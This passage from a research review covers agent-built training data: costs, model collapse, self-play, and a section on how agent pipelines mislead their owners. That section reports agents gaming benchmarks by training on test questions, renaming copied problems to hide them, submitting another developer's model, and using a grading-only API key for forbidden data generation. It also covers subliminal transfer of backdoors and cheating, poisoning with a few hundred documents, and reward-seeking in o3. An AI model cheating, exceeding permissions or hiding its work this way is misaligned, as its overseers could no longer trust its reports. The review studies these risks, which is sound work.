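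Making high-quality tasks also takes a lot of human time. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI labs and at start-ups that build reinforcement learning environments for *An FAQ on Reinforcement Learning Environments*. They report that stopping models from gaming the graders takes extensive iteration, and that quality is hard to maintain as the number of task writers grows. According to Epoch AI, tasks in GDPval, a test of professional work in 44 occupations, had five expert contributors on average and went through several rounds of review. But GDPval is a poor guide to what a training task costs, because it is used for evaluation. Mechanize explains that labs pay more per task for evaluations than for training, because training needs far more tasks.

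These figures aren't directly comparable to the $12, which covers only an agent's tokens. In a fair comparison, people and agents would write tasks from the same originals for the same target model. Both sets of tasks would have to pass the same gate and fall within the same difficulty band, and the cost of each would include rejected drafts, test attempts and review. AutoDataBench would suit this comparison well, but Haotian Luo and colleagues didn't test any human writers.

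### When every trial is a large training run

Trials in these studies are cheap because the models are small or the training is short. The table shows what ten trials would cost at $3 per H100-hour.

| One trial | H100-hours | Cost of ten trials |
|---|---|---|
| Curation-Bench, image-caption model, with testing | 4 | $120 |
| DataComp-LM, smallest run | 26 | $780 |
| DataComp-LM, largest run | 7,300 | $219,000 |
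| Olmo 3, pretraining of the 32-billion-parameter model | 1.16 million | $35 million |

The agent's tokens may be the largest expense at the bottom of this range, but they are negligible at the top, where almost any amount of extra reasoning is worthwhile if it avoids a single trial.

AI companies spend most of their research computing budgets on work other than final training runs. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimate that final runs made up 9.6% of this spending at OpenAI in 2024 and, over later periods, 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax, both Chinese companies. The rest paid for experiments at various scales, synthetic data, unreleased models and other research. It isn't clear how much went to testing training data, but better tests could save a lot of money.

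Small trials are also getting cheaper. Willison (2026) quotes a calculation that training a model as good as GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019 and now costs about $73, using eight H100s for three hours. An agent could run a hundred such trials for the price of a few hours of a large training run. This helps only if data policies rank in the same order when tested on small models as on large ones.

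DataComp-LM found a correlation of 0.84 between policies' scores on its smallest and largest models. If scores at both sizes are roughly normally distributed, picking the best policy in small trials captures, on average, a share of the possible gain equal to the correlation. A developer would therefore get 84% of the benefit of testing every policy at full size, for under 1% of the cost.

However, that correlation depends on how much the policies differ. An agent that has been searching for a while compares policies that are all fairly good, so they differ less. If small trials were just as inaccurate, the correlation would fall to 0.61 for policies that differed half as much and to 0.36 for policies that differed a quarter as much. The results for the agents' pretraining text filters are consistent with this, since their tiny lead over random selection in small models disappeared in larger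 ones.

Small trials can also be systematically misleading. Suppose a strict filter keeps 100 billion tokens of excellent text from a pool of a trillion. A small trial on 10 billion tokens never has to repeat any of it, so the strict filter looks best. A full run on a trillion tokens would go through the same text ten times, and a looser filter with more variety might well do better. The agent wouldn't discover this by repeating the small trial.

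Researchers have tried to address this by testing each policy at several small sizes and fitting a scaling law, a curve that predicts performance at larger sizes. Kang and colleagues cite several such methods for choosing data mixtures. An agent could use them too, but it would have to use its budget to test fewer policies at more sizes. The agents in Curation-Bench mostly used theirs to test many small variations at one size.

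## Can models learn from model-written data without getting worse?

Agents fill many of their datasets with text from other models because it is cheap and they can generate as much as they need. But if every new model learns from the output of an earlier one, mistakes and gaps could build up with each generation.

### What model collapse is

*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) describes how models get worse when they are repeatedly trained on model output, a decline it calls model collapse. The models first gradually stop producing the rare words, facts and styles in the original data. Later, their output loses most of its variety and bears little resemblance to the original text. The main cause is that a finite sample misses some rare things. The network may also be unable to represent the data exactly, and training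 may not find the best fit.

The researchers fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small model from Meta, on Wikipedia text. The model then wrote a continuation for every 64-token block, and the next generation of the model trained on these continuations. After nine generations, the model continued a prompt about medieval church towers with a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. The first model had a perplexity of 34 on real text (lower is better), and training on generated text alone raised it by 20 to 28 points. When each generation also trained on a random 10% of the original data, performance fell only slightly.

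The models generated text with beam search, which looks for the most probable continuation and so leaves out unusual ones. The decline would probably have been slower with ordinary sampling.

### The simplest case, step by step

Suppose the "model" is just a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². Draw n numbers from it and fit a new normal distribution by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the mean and variance that make the sample most probable. The new mean is the sample average m, and the new variance is

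v = (1/n) × Σ(xᵢ − m)².

The numbers lie closer to their own average than to the true mean, because

Σ(xᵢ − m)² = Σ(xᵢ − μ)² − n(m − μ)².

The first term on the right has an expected value of nσ². An average of n numbers has a variance of σ²/n, so the second term has an expected value of σ². Therefore

E[v] = (nσ² − σ²)/n = (1 − 1/n)σ².

If each generation fits its distribution to n samples from the last one, the expected variance after k generations is (1 − 1/n)ᵏσ², where σ² is the original variance. With n = 100, about 37% of the original variance remains on average after 100 generations. The median is lower, at about 13%, because a few runs with a large variance pull up the average.

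Dividing by n − 1 instead of n when estimating the variance removes the bias, so the expected variance stays constant across generations. Shumailov and colleagues proved that the variance still goes to zero in this case. Each generation multiplies the variance by a random factor, and equal percentage falls and rises don't cancel out. For example, a 10% fall followed by a 10% rise leaves 99% of the original variance.

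The example shows that sampling alone destroys information, even when the model has exactly the right form. Rare words can be lost this way. A word that occurs once in a corpus of n words has a 37% chance of not appearing in the next n words the model writes. For a word that occurs ten times, the chance is about 0.005%.

The example doesn't show that language models are about to collapse. With a million samples instead of 100, 99.99% of the expected variance would remain after 100 generations. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (2024) estimates that the time to forget a word is roughly proportional to how often it occurred in the original corpus, so common content is safe for a long time. But the example ignores the errors language models make that don't shrink with more samples. It also ignores that developers normally keep their old data and filter what a model writes.

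### Keeping the old data

In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when model-written data are added to the old data instead of replacing them. They trained small language models of 9 to 125 million parameters on a collection of children's stories. Each model then wrote a collection of the same size for the next model to train on. When the new stories replaced the old ones, the error on test stories rose with every generation. When they were added to all the earlier stories, the error stayed level or fell. The size of the training set alone doesn't explain the difference, because the models still got worse when the generated set grew just as large but left out the original stories.

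Gerstgrasser and colleagues also proved a bound for linear regression. Each generation has T data points with d inputs, and the noise in the answers has variance σ². With c = σ²d/(T − d − 1), the test error after n generations is

c × n if new data replace old, and

c × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²) if data accumulate.

When each generation's data replaces the previous data, every generation adds c to the squared error, which reaches 10c after ten generations. When the data accumulates instead, the i-th batch makes up only 1/i of the data when it arrives, so its noise adds only c/i². The total squared error is then about 1.55c after ten generations and never exceeds π²/6 times c, or about 1.64c.

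The proof assumes that the true relationship is linear, that every generation reuses the same inputs and adds the same amount of data, that the noise is independent each time, and that nobody deletes the real data. Even then, the error can end up 64% higher than that of the first model, which learned from real data alone. Accumulating data therefore limits the damage but doesn't improve the model.

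The bound may not hold for every kind of model either. In an experiment with generated faces, the error kept rising slowly even as data accumulated, and details such as glasses disappeared. Too much accumulated synthetic data can also leave the final model worse than one trained only on real data, a problem that *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) cites. Adding fresh real data in each generation is another remedy, which *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) reviews.

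### Mixing generated and natural text in pretraining

Developers already train models on very large amounts of generated text. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes more than 8 trillion generated tokens, about 6.5 trillion of them rephrased web text. Trinity Large trained on 17 trillion tokens from a mix of 20 trillion, so generated text may make up around 40% of its training data.

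In the largest controlled study, *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) trained more than 1,000 models with up to 3 billion parameters on up to 200 billion tokens. A 7-billion-parameter model produced the synthetic text by either rephrasing web pages or writing textbook chapters from scratch. At the larger data budgets, models trained on one third rephrased text and two thirds web text reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster than models trained on web text alone. Training on rephrased text alone was no faster than training on web text, and training on textbooks alone was clearly worse. In a finer search, the best share of rephrased text settled at about 30%. The web text was unfiltered, so some of the gain may come from cleaning that a good filter would also have done.

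Other studies found quite different proportions. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) reports gains at every share of rephrased text from 10% to 90%. The average benchmark score peaked at 16.8 when the share was 60% to 80%, compared with 13.8 for the baseline. The gain was several times the variation between training runs, but the models still needed natural text for common sense and variety. The best share was probably higher partly because the studies used different measures. Kang, Ardalani and colleagues tested how well a model predicts mostly human text, which favours natural data, while training on clear, well-organised facts helps a model answer benchmark questions.

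*It's All Training* (2026) tests training entirely on model-written data. Its corpus, SYNTH, is based on 50,000 Wikipedia articles and includes worked reasoning. A 600-million-parameter model trained on SYNTH scored at least ten points higher than the same model trained on web data, even after the web-trained model had received post-training. However, SYNTH was also designed to do the job of post-training, and the models that wrote it had been trained on far more than 50,000 articles.

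These experiments cover a single generation, so they can't show what happens when the trained models write the next corpus. They do contradict the strongest warnings about collapse, that a model is harmed even when only 1% of its training data is synthetic.

### Where new information comes from

A model can't discover facts about the world just by writing. Let W be the world, M a trained model and S the text it writes without outside help. Then

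I(W; S) ≤ I(W; M),

where I is mutual information, a measure of how much one thing reveals about another. The text can't contain more about the world than the model does. Anything new has to come from outside:

| Source | What it adds | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A stronger teacher | Knowledge and methods the target model lacks | DeepSeek-R1 writing solutions for Qwen2.5 in DataFlow |
| Outside documents | Facts | The papers and legal documents in Autodata |
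| Program execution | The actual result of running code | Checking what a program prints |
| A verifier | Whether an answer is right | A proof checker |
| Selection among many attempts | Rare successes, if something can recognise them | Keeping only the repairs that pass the tests |

A model can improve by training on its own solutions if a verifier selects the correct ones. A model that solves a problem 5% of the time has a 96% chance of solving it at least once in 64 attempts, and training on that solution can make it succeed more often. The verifier provides the new information, namely which attempt was correct. Without a verifier, the model can only choose its most common answer, which may be wrong.

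The inequality limits how much information a model can gain, but the model can still become more skilled. The rules of chess determine the best move in every position, yet players improve with practice. Generated text can also make existing information easier to learn, as Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) showed in *Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining*. They used pairs of related documents from a corpus to train a model to write a new document from an existing one. They then used its output to pretrain a 3-billion-parameter model on up to a trillion tokens. This worked better than repeating the original documents and achieved a good part of the gain from having 20 times as much unique text. They used no other corpus or stronger model, so the gain came from connections between documents that ordinary pretraining misses.

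Model-written data could help when text is scarce. In *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026), a model with 400 million parameters averaged 43.6% on nine tests when it had to repeat 0.4 billion tokens, and 48.4% when it had as much unique text as it could use.

### Why a better teacher doesn't show self-improvement

Training one model on the output of another is called distillation. Suppose a teacher solves 80% of some problems, and a student's score rises from 30% to 60% after training on the teacher's solutions. This is no evidence that the teacher could raise its own score in the same way. If the student then teaches other models, their scores will tend to level off near the original teacher's 80%. A company that already has the best model has no stronger teacher to train it on.

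Many of the gains from agent-made data are at least partly of this kind. In RSIBench-Data, for instance, Claude Opus 4.8 wrote the example solutions. When Kimi K2.6 tried to improve itself there, it made no gain even with these solutions.

A clean test of self-improvement either lets no other model help make the training data or requires the trained model to beat every model that did. *Continually self-improving AI* (Yang, 2026) takes the first approach. Its work on bootstrapped pretraining improved a model without help from any existing instruction-tuned model.

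Rephrasing may involve less distillation than expected. Kang, Ardalani and colleagues found that text from a 70-billion-parameter model was no better for pretraining than text from an 8-billion-parameter one. If the student were mainly absorbing the teacher's knowledge, the larger teacher should have helped more. But the student had only a billion parameters and trained on 5 billion tokens, so it may have been unable to absorb the larger teacher's extra knowledge.

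### Absolute Zero: a model that sets its own tasks

*Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) replaces the teacher with a Python interpreter. One model both proposes and solves tasks, each consisting of a program, an input and an output. For example, the program might add up the squares of the numbers in a list, with the input [1, 2, 3] and the output 14. The model might then have to predict the output, find an input that gives 14, or write the program from examples of inputs and outputs.

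The system works in a loop:

1. The model sees a few earlier tasks and proposes a different one.
2. Python runs the program twice. The system rejects the task if the program crashes, uses forbidden packages or gives two different outputs.
3. The model attempts the task several times, and Python checks the answers.
4. The solver's reward is 1 for a correct answer. If a share r of the attempts succeed, the proposer's reward is 1 − r, or 0 if all or none succeed. Badly formatted responses are penalised.
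5. Reinforcement learning updates the model in both roles.

The researchers supplied only one task, a program that returns its input unchanged. The table shows average scores on outside tests before and after training.

| Starting model | Code | Maths | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 28.5 → 31.6 | 3.4 → 6.8 | 16.0 → 19.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 51.2 → 54.9 | 18.8 → 26.5 | 35.0 → 40.7 |
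| Qwen2.5-7B | 52.0 → 55.2 | 27.5 → 38.4 | 39.8 → 46.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 56.6 → 61.6 | 23.9 → 39.1 | 40.2 → 50.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 60.0 → 63.6 | 20.2 → 43.0 | 40.1 → 53.3 |

Maths improved most, although the model practised only on code. Among the Qwen coder models, the larger ones gained more.

Zhao and colleagues report that their best 7-billion-parameter model, trained with a method called Absolute Zero, beat the best rival trained on human-curated problems by 1.8 points. But that rival started from plain Qwen2.5-7B and reached 48.6, while Absolute Zero reached 46.8 from the same start. Starting from the coder version of Qwen2.5-7B, Absolute Zero did beat the methods that used curated data. So tasks the model wrote itself were about as useful as human-curated ones.

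It is less clear how much of this was new ability. Qwen's own instruction-tuned version of the 7-billion-parameter model scores 46.7, almost the same as the self-play version. The 14-billion-parameter coder also started with a lower maths score than the 7-billion one, which suggests that the starting scores understate what these models could do. The "zero" in the name refers only to the practice tasks, since the models were pretrained on huge amounts of human text and code. Self-play may have drawn out much that they had already learned from that data.

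Training the model to propose better tasks made surprisingly little difference. The plain 7-billion-parameter model scored 46.8 overall when the researchers trained both the proposer and the solver, and 45.4 when they trained only the solver.

### Where self-play stalls

Such a loop tends to stop improving the model early, though in principle the gains could continue indefinitely. *R-Diverse* (2026) reports that an earlier system, R-Zero, typically levelled off or got worse after three rounds, while more varied questions kept the gains going for five. *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* (2026) attributes such failures to task-writing models that drift towards trivial or unsolvable tasks.

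Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) found in *Survive or Collapse* that the filter on new tasks matters more than the reward. They ran a loop like Absolute Zero on Qwen3-4B-Base, which initially predicted programs' outputs correctly 14% of the time. When the filter admitted only programs that ran and gave the same output twice, accuracy rose to 67–71%. Without the filter, it fell below 1%, even when the reward depended on the true output. The task pool had filled with programs whose output changed from run to run, so there was often no stable answer to learn.

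The filter even kept training from failing when the solver was given no correct answers and was rewarded for matching its other attempts. Without the filter, this solver learned to give the same wrong answer every time.

When the filter missed some bad programs, a developer who watched only test accuracy would have had little warning of the problem. With 5% of the bad programs getting through, test accuracy barely changed, but the gap between agreement and correctness on the training tasks rose from 0.16 to 0.44. Test accuracy was still 65% when 20% got through, but only 0.4% when 40% did.

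A strict filter prevented collapse, but accuracy still stopped rising after step 440. It had risen quickly for about 160 steps, then more slowly while the model reused stored tasks. By step 440, fewer than 1% of the proposed tasks were entering the pool.

*Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (Bailey, Wen and colleagues, 2026) added a goal to the loop, which was to prove 3,323 mathematical statements. It used a 7-billion-parameter model that writes proofs for the proof checker Lean. For each unsolved statement, one copy of the model proposed an easier related problem, a second tried to prove both, and a third, the guide, graded whether the new problem was relevant and clearly stated.

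Without the guide, the proposer learned to earn its reward with long, artificial statements, more than 80% of which joined several claims with "or". These gave the solver more problems it could solve but helped it less with the real ones. The estimated long-run share of solved statements was 67.1% with the guide and 65.5% without it, a small difference when the estimates can vary by about 1.1 points. Seeing the target statements mattered much more, since a proposer that never saw them did no better than ordinary reinforcement learning. A proposer that didn't learn ran out of useful problems as the solver improved.

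The system eventually solved almost 10% of the 1,346 statements that ordinary reinforcement learning never solved, which is good evidence that self-made problems can extend what a model can do. It also solved more statements than a 671-billion-parameter model did with four attempts at each. But the small model had about 1,600 attempts at each statement over 200 rounds, so that comparison is weak evidence of which model is better.

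The loop also depended on outside help. People supplied the statements and rewrote the guide's instructions after reading its mistakes, and Lean checked every proof. *Steer, Don't Tell* (2026) describes another way past a plateau, for problems that earn a model no reward because it never solves them. The model sees a reference solution while it writes its training examples, so this method also uses outside information.

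### When to expect improvement or decline

Model-written data is most likely to help when it supplements real data and when something independent of the model, such as an interpreter or a proof checker, filters out bad examples before training. The supply of tasks or documents also has to keep changing as the model improves. Models are likely to get worse when each one is trained only on the previous one's output, or when agreement among a model's own answers replaces a check of whether they are correct.

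Training on model-written data is therefore more promising for code and formal mathematics than for law, medicine or creative writing, where automatic checks are rarer and a pipeline usually relies on another model's judgement. If the model that grades the data misses the same kinds of errors as the model that writes it, those errors will get through every time.

Most of the experiments with agents don't test for gradual decline, because each one trains an existing base model for a few rounds and then stops. Yujie Luo and colleagues measured low variety in GPT-5.2's datasets, but these experiments wouldn't show whether that harms models over several generations.

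## How can an agent-designed pipeline mislead its owners or pass on unwanted traits?

PostTrainBench forbids agents from training on the test questions, altering the test software or submitting someone else's model. Agents broke each of these rules at least once, though nobody prompted them to cheat.

### What the judge found

Rank and colleagues had another agent, GPT-5.1 Codex, read the code from each run and give one verdict on the data and one on the model. If the agent couldn't rule out overlap with the test, the data counted as contaminated.

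Rank and colleagues added more agents in a later round. The judge flagged five of them for contamination, 23 times in total, and never flagged Gemini 3.1 Pro. MiniMax M2.5 loaded all 448 GPQA questions, repeated them ten times, and wrote in a code comment that this was "to overfit to GPQA". Opus 4.6 copied HumanEval problems into its training script and added "_custom" to the function names, which made the copying harder to spot. After several failed training runs, Kimi K2.5 submitted Qwen's own instruction-tuned model and admitted it in a note inside the script.

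In another case, Rank and colleagues supplied an API key (a credential for using OpenAI's models) for grading only. About two and a half hours into a run, GPT-5.1 Codex Max noted that it was not allowed to generate training data with the key. Around the seventh hour, after repeated failures, it did so anyway. The researchers think the rule was no longer in the agent's limited working memory by then.

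Opus 4.6 had the most flags, 12 in 84 runs, and eight were for HumanEval. It had only 12 HumanEval runs, so if each flag belongs to a different run, two thirds of those runs were contaminated. The penalty replaces a flagged run's score with the untrained model's, which would then help explain why Opus 4.6's average on HumanEval was below that of untrained models with a few examples in the prompt.

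There is only thin evidence that more capable agents break rules more often. Rank and colleagues see a link because the best agent, Opus 4.6, also had the most violations. But Opus 4.6 ran every pairing three times, while Kimi K2.5 ran each once and broke rules on four different tests, so Kimi K2.5's violation rate was about as high despite its much lower score. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the second-highest score and no flagged violations. The judge can also miss violations or flag runs that broke no rules, and Rank and colleagues don't give its error rate.

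### Cheating, accidents and overfitting

Some of the contamination was probably accidental. The public copy of BFCL, the function-calling test, stores its test questions in a section labelled "train". GPT-5.1 Codex Max often trusted that label, and it trained three of the four base models on the test questions. Opus 4.6 once used a public collection of coding instructions that contained problems derived from HumanEval.

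Overfitting to the feedback test breaks no rule, but some behaviour falls in a grey area between overfitting and cheating. Opus 4.6 looked up the numbers of the BFCL questions its model had failed and generated training data for those failures. Rank and colleagues count this as contamination, although their instructions to the judge allowed agents to look at the questions. In RSIBench-Data, the agent's job was to read the model's failures and write data to fix them. In both benchmarks, targeting failures this way can raise the score more than it improves the model's general ability.

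Overfitting, accidental copying of test questions and deliberate tampering all inflate the score, but they need different remedies. A held-out test reveals overfitting if its questions differ in kind from those in the original test. Before training, the owner can catch accidental copies by searching the data for text that matches the test questions. These checks aren't enough if the agent can access the held-out questions or rewrite the grading software, so the owner also has to block its access to both the questions and the software.

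### How numbers can carry a preference

A dataset can pass all of these checks and still change the model in ways nobody intended. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues described subliminal learning, in which a target model picks up a trait of its teacher from data unrelated to that trait.

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the main experiment with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They instructed one copy of the model, the teacher, to love a particular animal and had it continue lists of three-digit numbers. They removed every reply that contained anything except numbers and separators, then trained the target model, a fresh copy without the instruction, on 10,000 of the remaining lists. They then asked the target model about its favourite animal in 50 ways. When the teacher's animal was the wolf, the share of answers that mentioned wolves rose from 8.9% to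 as much as 50.4%.

Cloud and colleagues found that the preference did not transfer between models with different starting points, such as from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. They give a gradient argument for why a shared starting point matters.

Suppose both models start from the same parameters, and learning the trait moves the teacher's parameters by a small step d. On any input, the teacher's outputs then change by about Jd, where the matrix J describes how the outputs respond to each parameter. The target model trains to close this gap. If it minimises the squared error with learning rate η, its first step is ηJᵀJd. The overlap between the two steps is

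d · (ηJᵀJd) = η‖Jd‖².

A squared length can't be negative, so imitating the teacher never moves the target model against the teacher's step. If d strengthened the trait, the target model's step will usually strengthen it too, whatever the input was about. A model with different starting parameters has a different J, so matching the same outputs could strengthen the trait, weaken it or leave it unchanged.

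*Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) notes that this proof holds only near the shared starting point and doesn't cover a whole training run. Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, tested whether the effect lasts, using small networks that recognise handwritten digits. Each network had ten outputs for the digits and three spare ones with no meaning. The teacher learned to recognise digits, while the target network learned only to match the teacher's spare outputs on images of random noise. Although it never saw a digit during training, the target network classified 55% of digits correctly, compared with 10% for guessing.

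The two directions of learning were almost unrelated at any one step. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, averaged 0.0075. But it was positive on 78% of steps, and the small effects added up over roughly 300 steps. When Kitkana and Arora removed the part of each step that pointed towards recognising digits, accuracy fell to 10%, while the network matched the spare outputs just as well as before.

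### When the trait doesn't transfer

In language models, the effect depends heavily on the training method. Nief and colleagues found that it peaked at an intermediate LoRA rank that varied by animal, and disappeared when training updated all the parameters. It also depended on a familiar context. The model that mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers was trained and tested with the same opening instruction ("You are Qwen..."). When the test omitted that instruction, the model mentioned wolves in 12.9% of its answers.

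*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) also found the effect only with low-rank training, and traced it to a steering vector, a direction that shifts a model's behaviour when added to its internal activity. Instructing the teacher to love an animal acts much like adding such a vector, and the target model learns a similar one. For four of 16 animals, adding the vector directly never made Qwen name the animal, and those four preferences did not transfer through training data either.

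The dependence on LoRA offers limited protection, because agents use LoRA often. In PostTrainBench, GPT-5.3 Codex used it in nearly every task, and RSIBench-Data trained every target model with it. The need for a shared starting model offers more protection, because in most of the experiments with agents, the teacher and the target model came from different families, such as Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen in RSIBench-Data. The risk is greater when a company trains one version of its own model on data generated by another version, and in any loop where a model learns from its own output.

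### Skills, backdoors and cheating

*Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) tested whether several traits more serious than a harmless fondness for wolves also transfer. In every test, the teacher and target model came from the same base model.

The first was the skill of counting letters in a list of words. They trained a teacher model to do this and collected its answers to 11,000 unrelated instructions. Training the target model on these answers raised its counting accuracy from 27.3% to 59.8%. The same kind of data had no effect on a model from another family, Nemotron.

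Next they built a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only after a trigger. The teacher answered in French whenever a prompt contained a female name. After training on the teacher's number lists, which contained no names or French, the target models answered in French for 23.5% of prompts with female names and for no other prompts.

In the third experiment, the teacher cheated at chess, for example by overwriting the position on the board. The game was set up so that a model could win only by cheating. A target model trained on number lists from this teacher tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the untrained model and at most 7.3% for models trained on numbers from other teachers.

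The main backdoor result and the chess result depended on training the target models on the probabilities that the teacher gave to its 32 most likely next tokens. These probabilities reveal far more about the teacher than the token it chose. With text alone, the backdoor needed 50 times as much data and reached 17.0% at its peak and 8.5% at the end. An agent that buys examples from a commercial model usually gets only text, so it is less exposed, although the letter-counting skill did transfer through ordinary answers.

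### Why reading the data isn't enough

A content filter looks for examples that mention or display the unwanted trait, but here no single example does, because the signal lies in slight differences in the teacher's choice of numbers or words. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, Gisler, He and Qiu (2026) used a teacher model with a favourite animal to paraphrase text, and strictly removed any paraphrase that changed the meaning. The target model's preference for the animal still rose by up to 19 percentage points. The preference transferred even when the text contradicted it.

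In *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?*, Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues (2026) tried to find the responsible examples by their effect on training instead of their content. For each token, they estimated how far training on it would push the model towards naming the teacher's favourite animal. When Qwen learned to prefer dogs, the top 10% of tokens had the same effect as the whole dataset. The method worked less well for elephants, and removing whole examples was unreliable across models. The best method overall compared the teacher with similar teachers that had other favourite animals, but an owner who doesn't know which trait to look for can't easily build those comparison teachers.

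*Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) reports better results from a method that finds and blocks the transfer without lowering performance on the intended task. The tests covered animal preferences in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, so they don't show how well the method would work against a backdoor.

For now the simplest precaution is to use a teacher from another model family, but this doesn't cover data selection. In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026), a small model scored 740,000 existing pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected, by how much an instruction to be sycophantic (to flatter the user) strengthened its preference for the preferred answer. Training on the 25,000 highest-scoring pairs made target models more sycophantic than training on random pairs did, even when the target models came from a different family than the small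 model. The same procedure worked for misaligned behaviour.

The scoring model wrote none of this data. The researchers chose the trait on purpose, which an agent in Curation-Bench has no reason to do. But an agent that ranks examples by its own judgement applies a similar filter, and nobody would notice a shared leaning by reading the chosen examples one at a time. Someone would have to test the trained model to find it.

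### A few hundred poisoned documents

Agents also bring in data written by other people, some of whom may be hostile. An attacker can poison a dataset by planting documents that teach the model a backdoor. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that the success of such an attack depends on the number of planted documents and hardly at all on their share of the data. Researchers had assumed that the attacker needed a certain share, which would have made large models hard to attack.

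Researchers pretrained 72 models, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, on data that included poisoned documents. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. The attack was meant to make a model write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise. It failed with 100 poisoned documents but succeeded with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens.

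In a fine-tuning experiment, Souly and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests but mixed in examples where it complied with them after a trigger. The attack's success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples and barely on the amount of clean data. In a separate pretraining experiment, further training on clean data weakened a backdoor, but slowly.

Making a model write gibberish is a mild harm, and the largest model tested had 13 billion parameters, far fewer than the largest current models. But an attacker who needs only a few hundred documents can write them by hand, and agents make it easier to get those documents into training data. In ParetoRSI-Gym, agents downloaded public datasets and almost never opened an example in full before choosing thousands. Each agent also tends to return to the same datasets, so an attacker could guess where to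 plant the poisoned documents.

Reading a sample helps find poisoned examples in small datasets. If 250 of 40,000 examples are poisoned, reading 100 at random gives a 47% chance of seeing at least one. In the pretraining data of the 13-billion-parameter model, reading 1,000 random passages of similar length would give about a 0.16% chance of seeing a poisoned one.

The agent's own selection rule may remove poisoned examples or concentrate them. A rule that favours predictable text would discard random tokens. The winning policy in Curation-Bench favoured examples with a high loss, which would include random tokens, although its noise filter would probably have caught many of these. A fluent answer to a harmful request might well pass either rule. Ordinary test scores wouldn't reveal the backdoor, since the model behaves normally until somebody uses the trigger.

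A record of where each example came from limits the damage from an attack, though it doesn't prevent one. If somebody later finds that a source is poisoned, the owner can identify the affected models and retrain them without it. An owner can also restrict the agent to approved sources, but then the agent can't use new datasets it might otherwise have found.

### Tasks that teach a model to please the grader

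In reinforcement learning, the tasks and verifiers determine which behaviour earns a reward. A model may become reward-seeking, meaning that it does what it believes the grader rewards instead of what its developers want. A reward-seeking model is hard to tell apart from one that does what its developers want, because both act the same way whenever the grader rewards the behaviour the developers intended.

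In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model seeks reward by changing its beliefs about what the grader rewards. They fine-tuned two copies of a saved version of OpenAI's o3, each on a different set of invented documents. One set implied that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership values honesty, and the other implied the reverse. Both copies then faced a coding task that they could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. If the model ignores the grader, the copy trained to believe that the grader rewards finishing the task should be no more likely to break the promise than the other copy.

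| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader supposedly rewards finishing | Broke it when the grader supposedly rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

These versions came from a capabilities training run without safety training, so they are not the o3 that people used. The late version already broke the promise about 87% of the time before it read any documents. Learning that the grader rewards honesty changed its behaviour.

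The tendency to side with the grader also rose during training, on average over 14 coding tests, while responses to conflicts that didn't involve a grader changed little. The researchers then applied the method to versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b that others had trained to cheat for reward. These versions shifted towards the grader's supposed wishes by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model.

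In a course project, *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) applied the method to another model, the open model Olmo 3, before and after reinforcement learning and did not find the effect. The amount or kind of training may explain the difference. With one positive and one negative case, it is too early to say how common reward-seeking is.

A simple calculation shows how a choice of tasks could produce it. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) borrows the Price equation from evolutionary biology. If training multiplies the frequency of each kind of attempt by a factor w, the average level of a trait T changes by

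ΔT = Cov(w, T) / mean(w),

as long as the attempts themselves don't change. Suppose a model reasons about the grader in 20% of its attempts. Those attempts succeed 60% of the time and the others 40%. If a pipeline keeps only the successes for training, w is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. The covariance is 0.12 − 0.44 × 0.2 = 0.032 and the mean of w is 0.44, so the trait rises by 7.3 percentage points, to 27.3% of the examples.

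A trait can spread just because it tends to occur in successful attempts, even if it doesn't cause the success. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* tests this with a small artificial policy trained with GRPO. Traits became more common if they went with high reward and rarer if they went with low reward, much as the equation predicts. In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues develop a related framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. They have checked it on several reinforcement learning pipelines.

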